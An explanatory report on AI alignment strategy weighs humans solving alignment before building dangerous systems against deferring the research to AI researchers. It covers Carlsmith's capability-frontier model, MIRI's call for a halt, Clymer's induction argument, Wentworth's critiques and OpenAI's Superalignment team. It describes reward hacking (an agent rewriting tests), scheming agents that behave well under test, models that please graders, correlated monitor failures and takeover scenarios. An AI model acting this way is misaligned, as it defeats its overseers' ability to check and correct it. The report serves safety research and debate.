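# Preventing AI alignment failures directly or leaving the research to future AI systems

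## What the two strategies are and how they differ

AI alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody checks its work. Nobody has yet shown how to do this for systems much more capable than people, and researchers disagree about who should work it out. In the first strategy, humans find and verify a solution before anyone builds a system whose failure would be catastrophic. In the second, humans build AI systems good enough to do alignment research and leave much of the work of finding a solution to them.

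### Failures that allow no second attempt

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system acts on aims that its developers did not intend. Many such failures are minor. For example, a coding agent told to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests instead of fixing the program. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent scores well on a measure of success without achieving what it is meant to measure. A programmer who notices can restore the tests and adjust the training.

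Scheming is harder to deal with. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) defines a scheming agent as one that covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Such an agent has a reason to behave well in the tests that would expose it, but as long as people can switch it off, they can catch it, study it and try again.

This debate is about failures that people could not correct afterward. On most accounts, such failures become possible somewhere on the way to superintelligence, AI that is much more capable than the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at the AI company Anthropic, makes this idea more precise in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024) by asking when an AI system would first have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tried. Once a system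 has that advantage, people can no longer rely on its inability to take over and are safe only if it chooses not to. If it did take over, nobody would be in a position to correct the failure.

The problem can arise even if no single system has this much power. Carlsmith also considers groups of AI agents that could take over by coordinating, and agents that never coordinate but seek power so close together that humans cannot deal with one case before the next begins. He thinks people should try to ensure that no single agent can ever take over, and that they might succeed. He is less hopeful about groups, because the obvious way to restrain one superintelligent agent is to have other powerful agents watch it, and then the agents collectively hold the power.

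Failure on a "first critical try" would be final, but that does not make it likely. Carlsmith points out that a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try too, since a person who dies of poison learns nothing, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. People also sometimes get very difficult things right the first time. They landed on the moon after a great deal of practice in conditions that were less dangerous and similar enough to learn from. To show that failure is likely, one must also show that practice on weaker AI systems will not teach people enough about stronger ones.

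Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), think that tests on AI systems too weak to take over are poor evidence of how a system that could take over would behave. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare such tests to trying out your colleague Bob as mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of the country. Bob knows that the townspeople can still throw him out, so his good conduct is poor evidence of what he would do with an army. A developer can try to fool a weak system into believing that it could take over, but a system that falls for the trick differs from one that sees a real chance and understands it.

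Plans to fix problems later can also fail. Yudkowsky's example, in *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), is the Viking 1 lander on Mars, which NASA had built to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, NASA sent an update to protect the lander's battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and NASA never regained contact.

These comparisons show that irretrievable failure is possible and that clever people have run into it, but they don't establish how likely it is with AI. Several readers who argued over Yudkowsky's essay eventually agreed that everyone expects experiments on weaker systems to teach something, but they disagreed about whether people would learn enough. Much of the choice between the two strategies depends on that question.

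### Who finds the solution, and when

One question separates the strategies: who finds the solution, and do they find it before or after the more capable system exists?

Under **direct prevention**, humans find and verify methods for avoiding alignment failures before building systems whose failure would be catastrophic. **Deferral** leaves a substantial part of the search for these methods to later, more capable AI systems.

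Suppose a company has a model, A, whose behaviour its engineers can check reasonably well. It could also build a successor, B, that could take over if it chose to. Under direct prevention, people must work out how to align B, and be confident the method will work, before B is built. Under deferral, people must make A safe and useful enough to do research, and A then does much of the research on how to align B.

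Both strategies require people to solve an alignment problem first. Deferral replaces the problem of aligning B with that of aligning A, which its supporters expect to be easier. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith compares a "humans-only path" to superintelligence with a path through AI researchers at the level of top human experts, and prefers the second for roughly this reason.

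Supporters of direct prevention may still think that alignment is solvable. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of the ways he expects alignment to fail, Yudkowsky says that none of the difficulties would be beyond human science if people had a hundred years and could keep retrying. He doubts that they will get either. The humans who do the work could also be more intelligent than people are now. MIRI's January 2024 strategy update reports that Soares and Yudkowsky would rather see people enhance human intelligence first and have the enhanced humans solve alignment.

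The British statistician I. J. Good stated the idea of deferral in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which he drafted in 1963 and published in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

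Gizmodo's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* points out that people often omit the condition when they quote the passage. The condition matters because a machine that truthfully explains how to control it must already be under control to some extent, since an uncontrolled machine could keep quiet or lie. Good's proposal works only if the modest docility that people know how to produce is enough to obtain the greater docility that they don't know how to produce. Good did not conclude that people should wait. His paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine".

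Modern versions of deferral differ from Good's mainly in asking a weaker system for help. Good's machine is already ultraintelligent when people ask it for advice, whereas OpenAI's former superalignment team aimed to build a "roughly human-level" automated alignment researcher that would then help align superintelligence. People would still rely on the machine being docile, but they would have a better chance of checking it.

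### From coding tool to full deference

Deferral comes in degrees, and it helps to mark four points along the way.

At the first level, AI is a tool for coding and experiments. A human researcher chooses the question, asks a model to write the code or summarise the literature, and decides what the results mean. Almost nobody objects to this, and researchers who favour direct prevention can use AI this way without changing their position.

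In the second case, AI acts as a researcher under human judgement. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports alignment research, at any level of skill. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gave such agents ten known alignment failures to reduce. The agents proposed training methods and data, and public benchmarks measured whether failures such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) became less common. The agents looked for solutions to problems that people had chosen, and people also chose how to measure success.

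The third point is the alignment MVP, a term from the alignment researcher Jan Leike, who borrowed "minimum viable product" from the software business. Carlsmith uses it to mean AI that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. These tasks include deciding which problems matter and judging arguments that no experiment can test.

The far end of the spectrum is full deference, also called hand-off or passing the buck. AI systems then do virtually all the work of aligning their successors, manage other risks and make the strategic decisions. Humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the work is safe or good.

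Carlsmith distinguishes two ideas that are easily confused. "Alignment MVP" describes what an AI system can safely do, while "full deference" means that humans have stopped supervising the AI systems. Humans could keep supervising AI systems that are better researchers than they are, for instance by stepping in only when they see a problem. A reckless developer could also stop supervising systems that had never reached expert level. So an argument that AI systems will soon be excellent alignment researchers does not by itself show that humans should stop supervising them.

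*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes and criticises a plan that moves along this range over time. Developers first build agents that can do empirical alignment work, such as running experiments and designing evaluations, and confirm that the agents are not scheming. They then use the agents to build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents. With each generation, the agents do more of the research.

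Most actual plans mix the two strategies. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the ideal of direct prevention, in which researchers understand alignment so thoroughly before systems become dangerous that they can be confident when it has worked. The post argues that researchers are unlikely to get there in time, so the plan is to catch misalignment and correct it as it appears. Carlsmith wants a very large effort to automate alignment research, and also wants developers to be able to slow down. Even a plan that leaves as much research as possible to AI systems needs humans to judge whether the first AI researcher can be trusted.

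### The capability frontier and the safety range

How is either strategy supposed to keep people safe? Carlsmith offers a deliberately simple model in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025). Treat AI capability as a single quantity. A developer's **capability frontier** is the most powerful system it has built so far. Its **safety range** runs up to the most powerful system that it knows how to build and use safely. If we write C for the frontier and S for the top of the safety range, then safety requires

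C ≤ S

at every moment until superintelligence arrives, or for as long as people decide not to build it.

Three things help keep C below S. Safety progress raises S. Capability restraint, or deliberately slowing or stopping the development of more capable AI, limits C. Developers use risk evaluation to estimate S, which they can't measure directly. Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave where some of the ground is covered in slime that releases poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a weak flashlight, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

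Under direct prevention, human researchers raise S, the capability level that developers can handle safely, to the level of the dangerous system while C, the current capability level, stays where it is. Under deferral, the developer lets C rise as far as S allows, uses the resulting systems to raise S further, and repeats the process. Under full deference, AI systems take over safety research and risk evaluation, and also decide when to let C rise.

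An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose superintelligence is at 100 and S is now at 50. A developer following direct prevention stays at or below 50 until human researchers have raised S to 100. A developer following deferral builds a system at 50, uses it to raise S to 60, builds a system at 60, and continues this way until S reaches 100, after five extensions of the safety range. If the developer has a 0.95 probability of judging each extension correctly, and errors are independent, the chance of getting all five right is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

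This is not necessarily worse than direct prevention, which needs only one such judgement, but about a far larger jump, from systems at 50 that people can study to a system at 100 that nobody has seen. People might well be less than 77% sure of getting that judgement right. However, assuming that the judgements are independent makes deferral look safer than it is, because a scheming system that slips through at 60 will be doing the safety research for 70.

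The model also shows why direct prevention so often comes with a call to slow down. AI systems already help to build more capable AI systems, and Carlsmith worries that this loop could become very fast. If only humans raise S while AI systems raise C, C will overtake S unless alignment turns out to need little work or someone holds C back. Deferral is meant to speed up S as well, but it still requires holding C back whenever the research falls behind.

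Carlsmith acknowledges that the model leaves out the many dimensions of capability, the degrees of safety and, most importantly, the existence of many developers, each with its own capability frontier (C) and safety range (S). One company can carefully keep C below S and still share the consequences when a competitor does not. Carlsmith therefore treats restraint separately, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, and this report counts slowing development as a fourth position, though people can combine it with any of the others.

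| Position | What humans must solve first | What they leave to AI | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention first | How to align the dangerous system, with good evidence that the method will work on it | Coding, experiments and other help | Humans can find the method in time, and what they learn from weaker systems carries over |
| AI researchers under human judgement | How to get honest, expert-level research from AI systems, and how to tell good research from bad | Much of the search for ways to align more capable systems | Human checks catch bad or sabotaged research, and there is enough time and computing power to do the work |
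| Full deference | How to build AI systems that deserve trust without human review | Virtually all later alignment work, other risks and strategic decisions | The first trusted systems stay trustworthy and pass this on to their successors |
| Slowing development | How to agree on limits and detect violations | Possibly some help with monitoring and verification | The developers that matter comply for long enough, and researchers use the time well |

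## The case for preventing failures before more capable systems are built

Some failures would be permanent, so supporters of direct prevention want people to know how to avoid them before anyone switches on a dangerous system. A developer who leaves the research to future AI systems is betting that the missing knowledge will turn up along the way. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this bet to a space agency that sets out for the moon before anyone has invented metalworking. The agency builds its rockets from wood and has no theory of what material would survive burning fuel, but it reports good progress because it used maple in 2020 and now uses oak.

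The comparison is a bit unfair, since we know that wood burns but not whether today's alignment methods will fail on stronger systems. But it shows why supporters of prevention want an account of what success on the dangerous system would take. An oak rocket can be better than a maple one without getting anyone closer to the moon, and this year's model can behave better than last year's without bringing anyone closer to aligning superintelligence. People need such an account to tell whether better behavior is progress toward that goal. Supporters disagree about what the account should look like, so their position comes in three versions.

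### Theory, tested methods, or a halt

The most demanding version of this case is that a theory of alignment must come first. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives an example of the kind of theory he means in the discussion under his essay *Godzilla Strategies*. Engineers can build reliable storage out of unreliable hardware because Claude Shannon and Richard Hamming worked out the mathematics of errors. Using a little extra storage, an engineer can prove that a code corrects any single flipped bit and detects any two. If alignment had a theory that solid, Wentworth would be far more hopeful about using one AI to oversee another.

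Alignment research has so far produced only partial results. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* summarises one of them, a set of proofs about corrigibility, which is roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Soares and colleagues posed the problem in 2015. The proofs show that a narrow class of objectives makes an agent corrigible, and they bound the probability of failure when the agent learns or plans imperfectly.

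In a second version, which is closer to ordinary engineering, developers would align each generation of AI with methods that humans understand and have tested, and build the next generation only if they expect those methods to still work on it. AI companies already do something similar, but without the last condition. Gerrit Großmann (2026) surveys the current methods in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Developers train models on human preferences or on feedback derived from written principles, and they run monitors that inspect a model's prompts, outputs and actions. Work in 2026 included classifiers that use less compute to block attempts to misuse a model, and audits that found gaps in the coverage of monitors already in use.

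But these methods depend on human supervision. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older post on the same forum, argues that people won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably, so the methods will stop working where they matter most. Someone who holds the second version must then either stop building at that point or find a theory that extends beyond it.

MIRI holds the third version, which is that nobody should build superintelligence until the alignment problem is solved. This version doesn't specify what the solution will look like or who will find it. It also requires much more cooperation than the other two, which a single careful company could follow on its own.

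### Why MIRI turned from research to a halt

MIRI spent most of its history on technical research and turned to politics after years of growing pessimism. On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, that the institute's new strategy was "death with dignity", because humanity was not going to solve alignment or even try very hard. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said it thought the field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction.

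The release of ChatGPT had widened the range of views that people would take seriously, and extinction from AI had become a subject of public discussion. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter*, the institute had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time but "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about governments agreeing to hold back frontier development for a very long time. For both reasons, it made public communication and policy its top priority. By December, MIRI (2024) was calling an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier research, though it still supported some alignment work.

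MIRI believed that capability research was advancing faster than alignment research, which left slowing capability research as the remaining option. It did not claim that alignment research was useless.

MIRI (2025) planned to split its 2026 work between communications, increasingly in support of other people raising the alarm, and working out how to halt the development of superintelligence. Its Technical Governance Team had begun with broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the computing power that frontier AI needs, and had moved on to drafting a treaty. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes the continuing public campaign, including an op-ed in The Hill urging the US government to lead a global halt and a panel debate with Soares. The debate's host, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, ended by endorsing a treaty to ban superintelligence.

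### The dilemma for AI that solves alignment

One objection to MIRI's position is that AI could do the research faster than people can. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by distinguishing weak from strong superalignment. In weak superalignment, AI systems help human researchers with narrower tasks, mainly interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained model. In strong superalignment, an AI system itself works out how to align a superintelligence.

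They do not strongly object to the weak form, but they do not expect it to be enough. Jakub Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, reports that they accept that AI could help with interpretability but reply that seeing a problem does not mean being able to fix it. Even an engineer who could read a model's hidden aims perfectly would still need a way to change them without just teaching the model to hide them somewhere else.

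Against the strong form they put a dilemma:

1. An AI no smarter than the best human researchers could not work out how to align a superintelligence.
2. Nobody can trust an AI smarter than that until someone has solved alignment.
3. So no AI is both able to solve the problem and safe to rely on for the solution.

Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI able to solve alignment "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". A human-level AI, they say, would admit that the problem was beyond it if it were honest. In the book's online supplement, they also reject the option of building the smarter AI and checking its proposals instead of trusting it, because they claim humans can't tell which proposed solutions to alignment are right.

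The first premise is in tension with Yudkowsky's own view, in *AGI Ruin*, that human scientists could solve the problem with a century and unlimited retries. If so, people lack time and second chances, not intelligence. A human-level AI could provide at least the time, but it could not provide second chances with a system able to take over. The premise is therefore more plausible if it means "could not solve the problem without testing solutions on the dangerous system", but then it applies to every researcher, human or AI, however intelligent.

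### Clymer's reply: one small step at a time

The AI safety researcher Josh Clymer denies that any single AI has to solve the whole problem. In *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), he imagines 10,000 copies of an AI equivalent to the most competent and trustworthy researchers alive, each running at ten times human speed. In six months they would do 50,000 researcher-years of work. But each copy would have only five years of consecutive thought, and some research can't start until earlier research has finished. Clymer admits this might matter a great deal, and suggests the AI systems could help arrange a short pause, which would be much easier to get than the decades-long moratorium MIRI wants.

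The more important part of Clymer's reply is that the task can be divided. The first AI systems to do this research need only align a successor slightly more capable than themselves, that successor aligns the next, and so on, so no system has to align one vastly smarter than itself. The first systems also don't have to be safe with unlimited power. Clymer calls that standard the "god emperor test" and remarks that most humans, even ethical ones, would fail it.

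In his example, developers train agents to do machine-learning research that would take a human expert 12 months, while they can still check whether the agents follow instructions. They then ask the agents to build a system that people can trust with 24-month tasks. Several agents could split up the work of evaluating a 24-month task. Alternatively, they could write forecasting questions from historical data, withhold the answers, and grade a smarter system on questions they couldn't have answered themselves. If this keeps working, each generation of AI builds a successor that follows instructions in more situations.

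The reply has the form of a proof by induction. It requires an initial AI that people can trust with year-long research, and it requires that each trusted AI can produce a slightly better one that deserves the same trust. If both conditions hold, a succession of systems would solve the whole problem, even if the dilemma's first premise is true and no human-level AI would solve it alone.

Commenters on Clymer's post objected to his starting point, accusing him of assuming that alignment is already solved. One of them pointed out that developers can check whether a model has tampered with the tests for its code. Nobody has such a simple check for whether a change to an AI makes it more or less likely to follow instructions, which is what alignment researchers need to know. Clymer replied that humans will not need to check the later generations of AI, any more than they would need to supervise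 superintelligences building giant solar collectors around the sun. He agrees that humans must align some system themselves, and claims only that it need not be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate.

The two sides could agree about how capable human-level AI is and still disagree about whether to trust it. Clymer asks why an AI that had learned to follow instructions on year-long research tasks would stop doing so on similar ones. That is a reasonable question if graders can check the work on both sets of tasks. But suppose one model has learned to follow instructions and another has learned to produce whatever graders approve. They would behave alike on research that graders can check, but on research that graders can't check, the second would do what looks good instead of what its developers want. Developers can't tell which model they have built from the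 fact that both kinds of task take a year.

Clymer concedes that early AI systems used as researchers might scheme by default. He thinks it could go either way, and that the arguments in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are compatible with a probability of takeover anywhere from 10% to 90%. A commenter objected that "it could go either way" may only reflect ignorance. The last digit of 139!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139, looks uncertain until one notices that 10 is one of the factors, so the last digit must be 0. The objection is fair, but it helps Yudkowsky and Soares only if they have a comparably good argument that takeover is likely.

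As the example of Bob the mock dictator illustrates, the rule for extending trust from one generation to the next has a weakness, because methods that worked on every AI too weak to take over may fail on the first that is strong enough. Kraus replies that Yudkowsky and Soares do not make clear why they expect such a sharp break. There could be one if capability jumps at some threshold, as intelligence did between chimpanzees and humans. Without a jump, people might keep learning from each small step. But even smooth growth eventually gives an AI its first real chance of taking over, and an AI that had been waiting for that chance could notice it without a jump in intelligence.

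### Commissioning work that nobody can judge

Wentworth (2023), in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, thinks deferral would usually fail even if the AI were honest and meant well, because the people ordering the research don't understand what they need. He compares this to a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert tries to explain that this is impossible but can't convince the client. In practice, such experts end up ignoring part of the request or supplying something that only looks right.

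Wentworth thinks the sketch understates the client's problem, because she has at least found a real expert. Someone who knows little about a subject also has trouble telling experts from people who are confident but incompetent, and developers face the same difficulty when they choose which behaviour to reward in an AI. Worse, the client may not notice that anything has gone wrong. People usually improve a bad product by finding and fixing its faults, which requires someone who can recognise them.

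In Wentworth's example, a user asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of the plan it has just proposed. The model predicts what text would follow such a question on the internet. A colleague with interpretability tools reports finding no attempt to deceive, and the boss concludes that the answer is trustworthy. Nobody has lied, but the answer has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Wentworth expects many people to catch this mistake, but he expects the mistakes made in practice to be subtler.

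He doesn't conclude that people should give up on AI help. A better interface would prevent some errors, but its designer has to know which ones to prevent. The best remedy is for the client to learn the subject, and even partial understanding helps. People who hope to leave alignment to AI should therefore work on the hardest parts of the problem now, so they know what to ask for later.

Jonathan Paulson, the first reader to reply, thought the argument proves far too much, because people often commission intellectual work they could not do themselves, and checking work is often easier than doing it. His example was Tim Cook, who could not design an iPhone alone but whose company sells them. Wentworth answered that successful outsourcing mostly has other explanations. Often the buyer could have done the work, the product is fairly standard, or other experts monitor the field, as doctors monitor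 treatments whose effects patients misjudge. He described how his uncle, who works in the septic business, had hired someone to write an app to keep track of customers, and the app was a mess. Another reader, Simon Fischer, said that people can see that software is slow and buggy without being able to write code. Wentworth agreed and said his uncle had noticed the problems, but that this had not enabled him to pick out a competent developer.

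A commenter called DirectedEvolution made a more careful version of the reply, arguing that a non-expert can commission work if success is easy to see, people able to do the work exist, and a reward can attract them. President Kennedy, for example, did not have to understand rocketry to see whether astronauts had landed on the moon and come back. Louis XV could offer plenty of money for a smallpox vaccine, but nobody at the time could reliably test one. The commenter said that alignment solutions can't be reliably tested either, and that if nobody can verify a solution, a human's proposal deserves no more trust than an AI's. Wentworth accepted most of this, but added that as people learn more, they can verify more and hence commission more.

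This exchange narrows the disagreement, since both men think that deferral depends on being able to check the results and that people can't yet check solutions to alignment. A reviewer of *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* adds that checking can't be hopeless in general. If it were, someone who had solved alignment couldn't convince anyone, and a human-only strategy would fail too. *Can an AI do our alignment homework for us?* argues that a long pause would not save institutions that couldn't check human safety work even with plenty of time. Wentworth's objection is strong against a developer who defers to avoid learning about alignment, but much weaker against one who uses the same years to learn about it.

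### Asking Godzilla for help

In *Godzilla Strategies*, Wentworth argues that using one AI to oversee, debate or design another is like asking Godzilla to protect Tokyo from Mega-Godzilla. Even if researchers list the ways such a plan might fail and find an answer to each, he says, Tokyo's mayor should refuse, because the list will miss some failure, and a single unexpected one is enough to defeat the plan.

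Many readers disliked Wentworth's Godzilla comparison. One wrote that engineers build reliable systems from unreliable parts every day, and another saw no reason to leave Mega-Godzilla unchallenged. In *Utilizing AI for alignment*, a critic tells Wentworth that researchers already use Godzilla whenever they run a Google search, which relies on a language model. This example shows that AI help is not always dangerous, but a search engine is a tool, and Wentworth objects to a plan whose safety depends mainly on one AI restraining another.

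The engineers' reply depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Suppose that ten safeguards each miss a dangerous AI half the time. If their failures are unrelated, all ten miss it with probability 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. Now suppose that there is also a 5% chance of some common weakness, such as a way of hiding that works on all of them at once. The probability that all ten fail is then

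0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5^10 ≈ 5.1%.

Adding ten more safeguards of the same kind hardly changes this, because the 5% does not change. The numbers are invented, but they show why Wentworth wants a theory of how the failures are related. He also warns that an extra safeguard can add new ways to fail.

One commenter suggested replacing the two monsters with a series of small steps, starting with an ordinary Tokyo policeman who helps train a slightly stronger one. One of these policemen might report that the next recruit would be a Godzilla and that he doesn't know how to prevent it. Wentworth answered that a chain of a hundred creatures just has more places to break. The commenter then proposed many interlocking chains, so that no single break would be fatal. This again raises the question of whether several could break for the same reason.

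Wentworth accepts that good interpretability tools might make it workable for one AI to oversee another, but his best point in the discussion is that tools that good would probably let people succeed without the overseeing AI. This assumes that humans could build and use those tools unaided, which people who favour deferral doubt.

### Enhanced humans instead of AI researchers

Yudkowsky and Soares would prefer that enhanced humans solve alignment, so they agree with supporters of deferral that the work may require someone smarter than today's researchers. Cognitive enhancement is any method of raising human intelligence, such as drugs, embryo selection or gene editing. Whole brain emulation would mean scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Nobody can yet emulate a human brain or make a good researcher much better than anyone alive.

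Relying on enhanced people or emulated researchers also seems like deferral, since it hands the problem to cleverer minds that do not exist yet, but the grounds for trusting them are different. Developers shape an AI by rewarding what it does, and an AI could behave well while having any of many different aims. An enhanced person starts out with human motives, and an accurate emulation of a kind researcher would copy her kindness along with her intelligence.

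Clymer defends AI systems trained to do research by asking whether a thousand emulations of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over. Presumably most would not. But the systems he is defending are trained rather than copied from a person, and his critics doubt that their motives would resemble an emulation's.

*Fake alignment solutions* gives another reason for wanting smarter people: for every true solution, there may be dozens that look right to the best experts but have a subtle, fatal flaw. A reply on the same page makes a rough estimate of the odds. Let p be the probability that someone proposes a solution that Yudkowsky and other experts accept, and suppose that about one accepted solution in 24 is sound. The chance of success is then p/24, or about 4% even if p is 1, so enhancing humans first would be the better choice if it had more than a 4% chance of working. Nobody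 knows the true ratio, but AI systems that produced proposals faster would mostly raise p, which can't go above 1. To do better than 4%, people have to get better at rejecting false solutions, and more intelligent people might be able to.

The route has serious drawbacks. Human motives are not always safe. Clymer describes a college friend who seemed kind but said that, given the option, he would kill everyone and replace them with matter optimised for pleasure. An emulation that people could copy and speed up would also be a powerful new agent. One reader of *Godzilla Strategies* asked what would happen if one of the Godzillas were an emulation of Yudkowsky running at a thousand times his speed. Enhancement through embryos takes a generation, so it makes sense only if governments can hold AI back for decades.

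### Too few people, too little time, nothing to test on

Even if humans should solve alignment first, they may not succeed. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argued that barely anyone was working on the core difficulties. It described many researchers as doing theory with little connection to real models, and most of the rest as developing techniques that would predictably fail on superhuman models. More people and money could in principle fix the problem, so this is a weaker objection than the one about time.

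*Could we automate AI alignment research?* raises the possibility that alignment is too hard for human researchers to solve, or that they could solve it but not before superintelligence arrives. AIs might then be the only researchers able to keep up. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* also presents automation as an answer to the worry that there won't be enough time. It says that even a few years' pause at roughly human level would help enormously, but calls such a pause unlikely. MIRI sees much the same problem but proposes a different remedy, and it considers a long halt more achievable than building AIs that can be trusted to do the research.

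The hardest problem for direct prevention may be that the dangerous system doesn't exist yet, so no one can study it. Wentworth admits, while giving his own advice, that people have no significantly smarter-than-human systems to test ideas on, and that by the time they do it will probably be too late. Supporters of deferral take this as a reason to wait for systems closer to the dangerous one. But a closer system is more informative partly because it is more dangerous, and at some point running the experiment would itself cause the accident. Theory attracts the first group of preventers because it might apply to systems that people can't yet test. Without the dangerous system, though, they can't easily check whether their theory describes it correctly.

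### What the impossibility results rule out

Some critics go further and claim that no general solution exists. Großmann argues that alignment is poorly defined, unsolvable where it is defined, and not enough to keep society safe even if solved. His position paper contains no new theorem, and its claim that alignment is unsolvable rests on other people's results.

Großmann cites a 2026 paper by Ayushi Agarwal on verification, the problem of deciding whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input. For standard feed-forward neural networks, the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case without the running time growing very rapidly as the networks get larger. For systems that can carry out any computation, it is undecidable, which means that no procedure gives the right answer in every case. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations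 can't in general certify behaviour over unlimited inputs. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues had earlier shown a similar limit on monitoring: for sufficiently expressive systems, no procedure can always decide whether an action will cause harm.

These limits apply to methods that must work for every system, so some systems may still be possible to verify. No program can determine for every other program whether it will eventually stop, but a programmer can write a particular program and prove that it stops. Similarly, developers might design one AI together with an argument that it is safe. Großmann acknowledges that the results describe the worst case and that people can solve narrow alignment problems under restricted conditions. He mentions Guaranteed Safe AI, a research programme that would combine a model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier, but objects that its guarantees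 would be only as good as the model and the specification. This is a serious practical worry, but it doesn't prove that the programme must fail.

The result about finite observations weakens part of the case for prevention. A developer who relies only on testing each generation can never establish that the system won't fail on the next input. The developer also needs some understanding of why the system behaves as it does. The same limit applies to an AI that does the testing, and greater intelligence doesn't make an undecidable problem decidable. These results are therefore not a reason to prefer AI researchers to human ones.

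Großmann's point about scale does not depend on computability theory. If a system has an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing at each use, the chance of at least one failure in a million uses is about 63%. People can recover from ordinary failures, but "almost always aligned" might not be good enough if nobody could undo the failure.

His other two claims go beyond the problem that MIRI wants solved. Developers can try to make a system accept correction without first settling what is good, even though people disagree about values and AI systems may change the values by which people judge them. He also cites experiments in which groups of agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but scored worse on ethical criteria. He concedes that none of the experiments established that the individual agents were fully aligned initially.

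Großmann criticises MIRI for wanting to stop AI development until alignment is solved, because a solution may never come and other protective measures would have to wait in the meantime. Whether the halt could end depends on what counts as a solution. It would never end if solving alignment meant finding a general test that certifies any AI in any circumstances. A more modest condition would be good evidence that one particular system, designed to accept correction, will do so. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* reports that aligning an AI to all human values is intractable, but that corrigibility is among the few objectives that avoid the main barrier.

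## The case for AI systems as alignment researchers under human judgement

People who want AI systems to do much of the research agree with MIRI that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. They conclude that humans should solve an easier problem first. Leike proposed this in 2022, when he worked on alignment at OpenAI. He argued that humans might or might not be able to find a complete solution, but that they could aim instead for an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the work of aligning more capable ones.

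Such a system would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster than they do and try many ideas at once. Leike also thought that people find it easier to recognise a good idea than to have one, so someone who could never have written the best of a million research proposals might still be able to pick it out. He repeated the claim in a 2023 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and said it holds for alignment research too. Much of the plan depends on this claim. Wentworth offers the client who wants seven perpendicular red lines as a counterexample.

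Leike saw one large drawback. A system that speeds up empirical alignment research may speed up other machine-learning research even more, because the daily work is so similar. He argued that machine-learning research would probably become automated anyway. That is a reasonable answer for a single company that can't stop its competitors, but it doesn't address MIRI's position that governments should stop all of them.

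### OpenAI's Superalignment team

A year later OpenAI, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), gave a new team four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. Leike led the team with Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist. OpenAI admitted that it had no way to control a superintelligent system and that its existing methods, which relied on human supervision, would not extend to one. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, then run it on vast amounts of computing power. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. Its standard for success included convincing other researchers that the problem was solved.

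The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI reassigned the remaining members, about 25 people. The journalist Jeremy Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had never received anything close to its promised share. He relied on about six anonymous sources, who said managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips. One source said nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

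These events are weak evidence about whether the plan could work, because OpenAI never tried it at the promised scale. They are better evidence about whether a company will keep reserving chips for such a plan when its products need them too. Leike moved to Anthropic and continued to pursue the idea there.

### How the plan is supposed to work

First, developers need an AI that can do useful research but could not yet cause a catastrophe, and they need good evidence that it is not scheming. The Superalignment team planned to search automatically for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model. It also planned to deliberately train some misaligned models to check whether its methods caught them. If a test misses misalignment that researchers have planted, then finding nothing in another model is little evidence that the model is aligned.

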